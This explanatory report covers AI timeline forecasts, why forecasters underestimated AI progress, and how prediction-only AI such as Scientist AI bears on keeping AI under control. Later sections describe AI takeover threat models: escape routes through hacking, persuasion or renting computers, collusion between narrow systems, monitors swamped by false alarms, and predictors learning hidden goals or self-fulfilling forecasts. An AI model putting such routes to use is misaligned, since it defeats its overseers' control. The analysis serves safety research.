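### How sensitive the early dates are

In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for AI that codes autonomously. By April, he had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Part of that change came from new measurements. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, and Kokotajlo and colleagues decided that it was doubling faster than they had thought. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, this takes off

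$$4\times\log_2 3\approx6.3\ \text{months},$$

or about a third of the change. That part came from moving the finish line.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is $U_0$ now, an Automated Coder needs $U_1$, and the doubling time is $d$ months, the wait is

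$$d\,\log_2\frac{U_1-1}{U_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's own estimates are an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The formula then gives 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

| Change to the estimates | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
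| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| The uplift is only 1.04 now | 44 months | spring 2030 |

The choice of capability threshold affects timelines fairly little because growth is exponential. The present uplift from AI matters much more, and people disagree about its size. Anthropic staff estimated it at 4x on average in a survey, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low.

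The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also extrapolates from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. However, he chose the inputs to all three, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence for that date than if three people had each used one method independently.

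The same update clarifies that the project's forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow progress, the real dates will be later than forecast, even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

### Updates since October 2026

Several prominent people shortened their timelines in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that AGI was two or three years away. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He has also acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously, so his public dates may be earlier than the ones he privately expects.

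METR's report on its access to Anthropic's internal data prompted more discussion of timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes an update from the AI Futures Project and a series of talks by Paul Christiano. Christiano once thought it unlikely that a small project could outcompete the world, but he now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He also worries that some people are overreacting to the report, which mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

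The best case against the early dates comes from records of how companies use AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that AI completes far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than METR's chart or AI 2027 would suggest. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Benchmarks mostly use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, without the unclear goals and missing information of real work.

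Naam and METR may disagree partly because they looked at different companies. METR's report was about Anthropic, while Naam used hardly any Anthropic data because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The generality view depends on AI doing *all* of a job, so Naam's kind of evidence is more relevant to it than benchmarks are, and that evidence suggests later dates.

### The point of no return

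These dates are for when a capability arrives, but anyone who wants to stop an AI takeover may have to act sooner. In the 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that they should care about the point of no return, when they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. An AI might not control any government until years later. Similarly, a climate disaster can become unavoidable long before it happens.

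In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a developer has built a superhuman AGI and is still keeping it confined. Nobody knows how to give it the right goals, other developers will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The other two examples don't require AGI. Weak, narrow AI systems could spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible, while safety research falls further behind. Or AI might be good only at persuasion, and powerful factions might use it to make politics so tribal that no government takes AI risk seriously.

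The evidence for the persuasion example is weak so far. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters in the British experiments, but most of its effect on people's opinions faded within months. Kokotajlo, though, imagines factions with more money and data using persuasion tools on people all the time. Fading is less of a problem for a faction that can repeat its message.

In principle, forecasting could bring the point of no return closer too. If companies used excellent forecasts to choose more profitable AI projects, they would have more money and more reason to oppose limits. But governments could also use good forecasts to recognize the danger in time, so it isn't clear whether better forecasting would bring that point closer or delay it.

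States competing for a decisive strategic advantage face a similar deadline. If one developer automates AI research in 2028 and its lead then grows every month, in 2029 a rival state might lose any realistic chance of catching up, even if nobody builds a fully general system until 2035. The Automated Coder would then be the milestone to watch, although it couldn't override anyone by itself. This depends on the lead growing, and current estimates suggest that AI research does not yet speed itself up enough to sustain that growth.

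A rough date for when people lose influence is useful for planning even if they lose it gradually, with no single day when it disappears. Kokotajlo accepts that this may happen, and that it may have begun years ago. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2035 and a treaty takes four years to negotiate. Diplomats might think they can wait until 2031, but if the AI industry will be rich enough by 2030 to block any treaty, they have to start in 2026.

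Planning around very early dates is also risky. thezvi thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return during 2027, though he considers this unlikely. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, but also if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Why good forecasters have underestimated AI

Most of these dates come from people who previously underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts, including Todd, did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

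In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people, and it later checked them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. But they overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology in general.

A more recent miss took less than three weeks to appear. In the survey that began on 20 April 2026, the Institute's median expert expected the best time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also gave 2030 as the date for eight-hour tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every four months or so, it would get there in about

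$$4\times\log_2\frac{8}{3.1}\approx5.5\ \text{months},$$

or before the end of 2026.

Some forecasts have been accurate, and others have been too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several benchmarks were good. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 points on a test of hacking. AI 2027 forecast progress that was too fast, and its authors now estimate that actual progress has been 70–90% as fast as in their scenario.

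The most striking miss was in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems, each with a \$1 million prize. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

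Mathematicians are arguing about how OpenAI reached its solution. Fortune (2026) reports a statement by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used several AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find a strikingly similar solution to part of the problem. The dispute affects who deserves credit more than whether AI made the difference, but it matters for scoring some forecasts. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI that works independently and a proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer from its 17 forecasters was December 2035, and an announcement is not enough to prove them wrong.

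### One mistake or a bad method

Bad luck could explain these misses, since about 5% of the events that good forecasters give a 5% chance should happen. AI capabilities also tend to rise together, so many wrong forecasts may come from a single mistake about how fast AI was improving. If a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 5% chance and the milestones are independent, the chance that at least five happen is about 1 in 16,000, but if the milestones either all happen or all fail to happen, the chance that all ten happen is 1 in 20. Todd's long list of failures could therefore be much weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems.

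This explanation is weaker for misses in successive years, because forecasters see each year's results before they make new forecasts. If progress is equally likely to be above or below their median each year, they will underestimate progress four years in a row only 1 time in 16, which is unusual but not enough to prove a bias.

The other explanation is that their usual method doesn't work for AI. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it a little for the present case. The Millennium Problems date from 2000, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them, which is a rate of about 4% a year. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years,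 this is

$$1-0.4^{1/15}\approx6\%\ \text{a year}.$$

The 5% forecast is close to both figures. This is what one would expect if forecasters treated 2026 as an ordinary year, though it may be a coincidence. Someone who reasoned from scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI systems as developers train them with more computing power) would instead have expected the chance to rise steeply from year to year. Relying on one big idea like this makes forecasts worse on most subjects, but AI may be an exception.

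The bad-method explanation seems somewhat more likely for long-range forecasts. A base rate can work well for predicting next month's benchmark score, because AI doesn't change much in a month. It is much worse for predicting a date twenty years away, which depends on how far the trend will go. This would also explain why Epoch AI's forecasters did fairly well on questions about the next year.

### Using AI forecasters to time AI

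If the misses were one correlated mistake, a government can use an AI forecaster's dates for AI without adjusting them. The dates may still all be wrong together, so fifty forecasts about AI give much less reassurance than fifty about unrelated subjects. If the method is at fault, the dates will keep being too late, and the instruction to favour the status quo, which Metaculus gives its own bots, would be the wrong advice.

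Correcting the bias is hard. Alexander asked the Institute's experts whether it would help to tell an AI forecaster to pretend that it agreed with people who expect very fast progress. They said this doesn't work, because the AI raises its numbers on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. He also considered asking the AI to assume that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and say which policies would help, but that is a conditional forecast, and AI systems were bad at those when the Institute tested them.

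A government could also adjust the forecasts based on the AI forecaster's record. If events it called 5% likely had happened 20% of the time, the government could treat every 5% forecast as 20%. But estimating the size of the correction takes many independent results, and AI milestones are correlated, which could also explain the past misses.

A cautious government would therefore plan for earlier dates than its AI forecaster gives, because the risk of missing the point of no return is worse than the risk of wasting money on early preparation. The next few years of results should help separate the two explanations. Superforecasters have already raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 more than other experts have. If they still underestimate the pace of AI progress in 2027 and 2028, bad luck will be a very unlikely explanation.

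## What each view implies for keeping AI under control

AI would be easier to control if prediction alone could give someone a decisive strategic advantage. A system that only outputs probabilities has no goals that would lead it to copy itself onto other computers or stop people from switching it off, as an agent's goals might. Its owner could still misuse it, but people have more experience restraining powerful people than superhuman machines. This argument assumes that the system will still only make predictions once people start to rely on it.

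### Building an AI that only predicts

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that people could lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would have intelligence but no goals and could only report probabilities.

The system would have two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then estimates the probability of a possible answer to a question by averaging over the theories. If two theories are equally good and only one implies that a drug is deadly, the system reports a substantial risk instead of relying on one theory.

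Ordinary language models learn by imitating text, including text by people who lie or want power. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as a record of what somebody said. If a company says its product is safe, the system would record that the company said so and estimate separately whether the product is safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that good prediction requires steering, since a physicist has to plan experiments. Under the proposal, the AI would suggest informative experiments and people would decide whether to run them. People would then do much of the steering, though the AI would still have to choose which explanations to consider.

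A system trained only to predict might also acquire a hidden goal. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, gives the example of a footballer who forecasts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the forecast come true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent this with "consequence-invariant" training, in which developers train the system on a fixed dataset and never use the effects of its forecasts to decide which version to keep. Training therefore never rewards the system for causing those effects, though it can still learn to predict them.

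They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\,R.$$

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

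Nobody can compute either number in practice, so the theorem is only as convincing as the reasons for thinking both are small. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a chatbot's messages for harm. For the chatbot to seriously damage the mental health of 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$.

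Nearly all of that reassurance depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If a single misunderstanding about how people become dependent on chatbots caused every mistake, the share would be 1 in 100. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without that assumption there is no estimate of $R$. The theorem also measures danger by what a perfect reasoner with the same data would expect, so it doesn't protect against harm that the data don't reveal.

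### Predicting what a researcher would write

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest treating existing language models as predictors of what people would observe in the world, and giving them conditions that make the predictions useful. For example, a user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the researcher's notes from a year later. If the prediction is good enough, it contains a year of research. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

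The main danger is that the model may predict what an AI would write instead of what a human would write. If someone asks for a brilliant paper from 2040, the most likely author may be an AI, possibly one that is hostile to people. An accurate prediction of what a hostile AI would write could be as harmful as text written by that AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing conditions that make a human author much more likely.

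This is harder than it sounds, because users can specify an observation for the model to assume, but not what caused it. Suppose the user adds that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him may infer that he has gone home to his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake.

A system that can predict a year of a researcher's work can also do the researcher's job. With enough computers, its owner could predict the work of 58,000 researchers at once, which would be much the same as owning 58,000 workers who could be copied. The strongest pure predictor would therefore have general human-level intelligence in most respects, and would differ from other human-level systems mainly in not acting on its own.

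### Turning a predictor into a planner

Its owner can easily add the missing part. Astral Codex Ten expects political consultants to ask AI forecasters how likely their candidate is to win if the campaign runs a particular advert. A campaign could automate this with a simple loop:

1. A program lists possible actions, such as running each of fifty adverts.
2. The predictor estimates the candidate's chance of winning after each one.
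3. The program carries out the action with the highest estimate.
4. It adds the results to what the predictor knows, and starts again.

If $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, the program chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\,Q(\text{win}\mid h,\ \text{do } a).$$

The predictor still has no goal, but the whole loop pursues victory as persistently as an agent would. Bengio and colleagues accept that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident. They would put any planning into separate software that people can inspect, and use the predictor to block dangerous actions. Their 2026 safety theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

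Choosing plans well takes more than a good predictor. Ten decisions with five options each make about 9.8 million possible plans. FutureSearch charged Astral Codex Ten \$8 for one forecast, so comparing all the plans would cost about \$78 million. Picking the best option at each step needs only 50 forecasts, which cost \$400, but misses any plan whose first step looks worse than the alternatives and leads to a better result later. The owner would do better with a second AI that suggests promising plans, and could train it by rewarding suggestions that the predictor rates highly. The second AI would be a strategist trained by reinforcement learning, the kind of system Scientist AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

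Searching through many plans also picks out those the predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 10% chance of working, and the predictor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest-rated plan will typically appear to have a 26% chance, although it is no better than the others. Averaging over several theories should reduce such errors, but a wide enough search will still favour overrated plans.

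Some mistakes would be much worse than a wasted advert. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a predictor trained on camera images, which can't tell whether a diamond is still in its vault or a thief has taken it and put a convincing picture in front of the camera. Similarly, a program that searches for the plan after which people look happiest on camera may choose one that only fakes the pictures. As with an agent, somebody must therefore specify the loop's goal accurately enough that a thorough search won't find a loophole.

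### When a forecast changes the event

A predictor can affect the world even if nobody builds a planner around it. Researchers call this performative prediction, after a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose predictions of house prices affect what the houses sell for.

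Suppose a predictor publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and depositors panic if the forecast is high enough. If the published forecast is $q$, the true probability of a run is

$$r(q)=\begin{cases}5\%&\text{if } q<30\%\\90\%&\text{if } q\ge30\%.\end{cases}$$

A published forecast $q$ of a bank run is accurate if $r(q)=q$, where $r(q)$ is the chance of a run once depositors have seen the forecast. If the predictor publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they panic and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish, and the choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

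If developers reward the predictor for its score after publication, the scoring rule determines which forecast it learns to publish. The expected Brier score is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast. Lower scores are better, so this predictor would learn to keep depositors calm. But that result depends on what the two probabilities happen to be. If they were 20% and 99%, the scores would be 0.16 and 0.0099, and the predictor would learn to start bank runs because they are easier to predict.

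Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because people react to it. Suppose a bank run has a 60% chance, but the government will guarantee all deposits if the forecast reaches 30%, which would cut the chance to 5%. Any forecast of 30% or more then makes the chance 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%, so every forecast is wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that accurate forecasts can exist even when people react to them, but their kind of proof doesn't work when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, as it does here.

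An accurate forecast may also be bad for everyone. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), forecasts can match outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the differences between those outcomes. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of insight when the forecaster can influence the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (2023) argues that a company with enough influence over people can profit by steering their behavior as well as by predicting it.

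Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways of dealing with this. Their 2025 proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. The predictor then gains nothing from influencing depositors, but people who read the answer may still react to it. If depositors are already nervous and the chance of a bank run without any forecast is 35%, publishing that figure raises the chance to 90%.

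Under the 2026 proposal, the predictor estimates the effect of publishing each possible forecast, and separate software chooses among the accurate ones by rules that people can audit. For the bank, the obvious rule is to prefer the forecast that causes less harm. Choosing a rule for an election is much harder. If forecasts of 45% and 55% for a candidate would each come true once published, whoever writes the rule helps choose the winner, though people can see that power by auditing the rule.

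### Trusting forecasts that nobody can check

The more accurate a predictor becomes, the harder it is for people to know when to overrule it. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. In five minutes, the system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. At ten minutes per source, a person would need about 35 hours to check them. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could have made the same mistake, and nobody will know until 2040.

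A long record of a system's forecasts helps only with questions similar to those in the record. Suppose a system gives a 5% chance to events that actually happen 10% of the time. With an ordinary statistical test, a government would need about 150 such forecasts for an 80% chance of noticing the error. It could collect that many forecasts about by-elections, but not about nuclear crises.

Scott Alexander expects people to trust a machine's numbers more readily than a person's. He writes that many people find it absurd when a human expert gives a candidate an 11% chance, but would accept the same figure from an AI because science fiction has led them to expect it. This is his opinion, not an experimental result, yet he dismissed the AI forecasts about a treaty he wanted. People may well ignore AI on matters they care about, even if they defer to it on others.

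Deference to a predictor undermines the claim that it has hardly any affordances. If a cabinet always adopts whichever policy the predictor rates highest, the predictor's output determines policy, even though it can only print numbers. The cabinet is then part of the planning loop and no longer a check on it.

Scientist AI is supposed to explain its forecasts and let users question each step. This would help experts find some errors, but a wrong explanation can still persuade people, as the British persuasion experiments suggested. Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor test whether an explanation's statements are consistent with each other. They admit the predictor might still have knowledge it can't put into words.

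### What the safeguards cost

Each safeguard removes some of the danger and makes the predictor less useful or more expensive:

| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| Train on fixed data and ignore the effects of published forecasts | The system can't learn from its results until the next training run |
| Train from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model | Developers must pay for another very large training run |
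| Ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast | The answer may be wrong once people see it |
| Withhold forecasts that are likely to cause harm | Users lose some useful answers, and silence may alarm them |
| Have another predictor check the first | The checker must be at least as capable, and may share its mistakes |

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates how withholding would work. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to serious harm, so the software returns "noprediction". Withholding works less well for public forecasts. If a regulator that publishes weekly forecasts for every bank leaves one out, that bank's depositors will guess that its forecast was bad.

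Withholding an answer can also be more dangerous than giving one. For example, an army may be worse off with no answer about an incoming missile than with a risky one. The 2026 safety argument depends on the assumption that giving no answer is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

Small risks can add up as well. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance if the system gives no forecasts, and each forecast raises the log-odds of disaster by 0.01, which is too little for the software to withhold that forecast. If the effects add up, 500 such forecasts raise the chance to about 13%. The software would need a limit on total risk as well as on the risk from each answer. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI alongside other controls that are partly independent of it, so that one mistake is less likely to defeat them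 all.

### What control requires if another capability is decisive

If general human-level intelligence is decisive, its owner will want copies that act as workers. Even if these workers predict well, they will be safe only if their goals are compatible with people's or if human oversight reliably catches them when their goals conflict. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training could produce the wrong goals. Developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, or the system may learn a goal that matches what they want during training but departs from it later.

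Overseeing an AI gets harder as the number of copies grows. If 58,000 copies each take 1,000 actions a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 raises about 58,000 false alarms daily. Staff who have to investigate them all may miss a real one. The copies probably share the same faults, so one confirmed attempt to escape is a reason to stop all of them, but this only helps if the owner is willing to stop its entire workforce.

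If strategic action is decisive, the developer has to find every set of abilities that would be enough for escape, and remove at least one ability from each set. Suppose a strategist could escape in any of these ways:

- by hacking, if it has access to a network
- by persuasion, if it can talk to staff
- by renting computers, if it has money and can contact sellers

Making the AI bad at hacking would block only the first route. Cutting off its access to the network, staff and money would block all three, but would also remove most of the reasons for having a strategist. The developer may also have missed a fourth route, which a system better than people at strategy would be more likely to find.

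Limiting each AI to a narrow skill or to short-horizon tasks would make escape harder, but several limited systems could still combine their abilities. A hacking system and a persuasive one, for example, might together do what neither could do alone. Bengio and colleagues mention collusion as a risk even with narrow AI. Developers therefore have to test the combinations of systems they deploy.

People who doubt that cognition gives decisive power would worry less about a system's capabilities than about how much power people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of limiting the power of capable systems applies to predictors as well as agents. Requiring officials to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's forecast would do little to restrain a hostile agent, but it might prevent a cabinet from gradually handing its decisions to a predictor.

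### Whether competition favours agents

A developer that builds only a pure predictor may lose to rivals that build agents, even if the predictor is safer. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that commercial and military competition was selecting for more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination could stop this. They hoped that coordination would be easier if a safer kind of AI could provide many of the same benefits.

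In a 2026 interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin says that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that "the world wants agents". Bengio now believes that developers could turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, they might not have to choose between safety and usefulness. Critics reply that the approach may be less sound in practice, and that it may come too late because other systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

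Speed is probably the strongest commercial reason to prefer agents. Anthropic's agents spend 80% of their session time waiting for people, so removing those waits would cut session time to a fifth if nothing else changed. A company whose rivals have removed such waits would be at a disadvantage if it kept asking a person to approve each step. The same pressure exists in war, where a slow decision can be worse than a slightly less accurate one.

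Competition could also weaken the safeguards on a system that never becomes an agent. Under consequence-invariant training, developers must not choose between versions by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be, but a forecasting company would naturally choose which version to sell that way. This does little harm with weather forecasts, but with forecasts about banks or elections it favours versions whose forecasts are self-fulfilling, even if nobody at the company intends this.

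Some buyers may still prefer predictors. A court, a central bank or a foreign ministry has to explain its decisions, and one serious accident with an agent could harm it more than years of slower work. These institutions also make some of the most important decisions in any contest between states, so agents could dominate in software and trading while governments continue to use predictors for decisions about war.

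Researchers could measure the agents' advantage by giving several teams the same computing budget in a strategy game against opponents who react. On some teams, people would choose plans with a predictor's help. Others would use an automated planning loop, and the rest would use an agent trained to win. If the agents won only when turns were very short, competition would favour them mainly where speed matters. If they also won when people had days to think, the case for relying on pure predictors would be much weaker.

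Outside the laboratory, researchers could compare organisations that stop requiring human approval with similar ones that keep it, to see which do better after counting the harm from accidents. The comparison would have to run for years, because an organisation that removes its safeguards may look more successful until its first disaster.

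## Who gains among developers, firms and states

Even an AI that its owner can control gives an advantage only while rivals lack it. How long the advantage lasts depends on what rivals need to copy the AI. A forecasting system needs a good language model, some software and up-to-date information, so a handful of people can build one. A workforce of human-level AIs needs enormous numbers of chips, which few companies or states can afford.

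### Why small firms lead in forecasting

Most of the best AI forecasters come from small companies that build scaffolds around language models trained by someone else. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest, the five best scaffolded bots beat a bot that used a plain model by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold improved scores by about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Scott Alexander estimated in 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

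The small forecasting firms' lead could last longer than six or nine months, because they can put each new general model into their scaffolds as soon as it comes out. But they depend on the big developers for those models, and would lose their lead if the developers built equally good scaffolds or stopped selling access to their best models.

Scaffolds are also easy to imitate. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the autumn contest and found almost no correlation between development time and score, although everyone who spent more than 80 hours won some prize money. The top 15 bots cost about \$1.40 per question. A forecaster may not even need a leading model. Mantic gave extra training to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and it then forecast past questions about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A small country could probably afford a forecaster nearly as good as a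 superpower's, if both relied on public information.

Private information is much harder to copy. Hürriyet Daily News attributes the systems' accuracy partly to data from private sources. An insurer, for example, knows which ships have asked for cover in a dangerous strait, and its rivals can't download that information. Cheap forecasting systems may therefore most benefit organisations that already hold private information, such as intelligence agencies and large banks.

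The customers so far include hedge funds and the British government, and FutureSearch's co-founder Dan Schwarz also expects interest from people who decide which medical treatments to fund. The buyers may gain more than the sellers, because competition will keep the price down if several companies sell similar forecasts, while a fund that trades on a forecast keeps the profit. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen expects ordinary investors without expensive AI tools to lose out on prediction markets. He also worries that Russia or China may have better systems. Outsiders could not easily find out, since a state that uses a forecaster only for its own decisions has no reason to enter it in a public contest.

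### Who can afford general intelligence

General human-level intelligence should favour rich developers more than prediction would, though training a system takes much less computing for whoever comes second. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which it trained with about $5.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP, or about an 86th as much. Kimi scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index (148.2 compared with 147.4). Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Moonshot would still have used far less.

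Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Epoch AI measured how far such models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which that model could plausibly have matched the best in the world. The lag averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

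Open models may lag closed ones by more than four months. The gap on the index averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's test is lenient, since it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the simulations that represent uncertainty about their scores. If the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, and the data don't include models that nobody outside the company has tested.

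Benchmarks with public questions probably also overstate the abilities of open models. Across 17 benchmarks, open models trail by roughly four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten when they are secret. Developers of open models may be training more closely for the public tests. Part of the difference could be measurement error, because testers with secret questions often run open models through outside companies, whose set-up may be faulty.

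Open models also lag further behind the leader than other big developers do. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, with uncertainty ranges of about ten points each. In spring 2026 nobody could have said with much confidence which of the three companies was ahead.

Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Suppose the company that could run 58,000 human-level copies published its system. A rival with a tenth as many chips could then run 5,800 copies of the same system. The rival's model would no longer lag behind, but the first company would still have ten times as many copies. So if the number of copies matters most, power will go to those with the most computing power and the money to buy it, even if every model is free.

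### What a lead of four months buys

The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. If this continues at a steady rate and a rival is $L$ months behind, the leader can do tasks that are longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/4}.$$

| How far behind the rival is | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|
| 4 months (open models, lenient test) | 2 |
| 6 months (open models, stricter test) | 2.8 |
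| 8–10 months (open models, secret questions) | 4–5.7 |
| 12 months | 8 |

A factor of two in task length is not a factor of two in power. For one thing, how much it helps depends on the task. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, and that the leader's system completes 16-hour tasks half the time while the follower's completes 8-hour tasks half the time. A system that completes tasks of length $h$ half the time then completes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$:

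| Length of task | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 3% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 1 in a million |

The leader's and follower's systems are almost equally useful on short tasks. On the longest tasks, the leader's system is a thousand times more likely to succeed, but it still fails too often for the advantage to matter much. The lead matters most on tasks of intermediate length, but even there the follower can compensate. If it can check the results of a 40-hour task, it can keep trying until one attempt works. This takes the follower 32 attempts on average, compared with about 6 for the leader, so a follower with six times as many chips could keep up. It could also have people break the task into shorter pieces. Neither method helps much with tasks such as negotiations, which can't be repeated and whose success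 can't be judged for years.

Power also depends on how a rival can respond. An army whose AI plans logistics twice as well won't be twice as likely to win if both sides have nuclear weapons. But a small lead could matter enormously if the leader used it to reach a self-sustaining loop of AI research first. Assuming a steady doubling time leaves out that possibility.

### Whether a modest lead can be decisive in a gradual takeoff

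In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that somebody could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI develops gradually. Paul Christiano had suggested that the transition to advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thinks that a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered the world at several points since industrialisation. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a lead of three years should have the same effect, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should.

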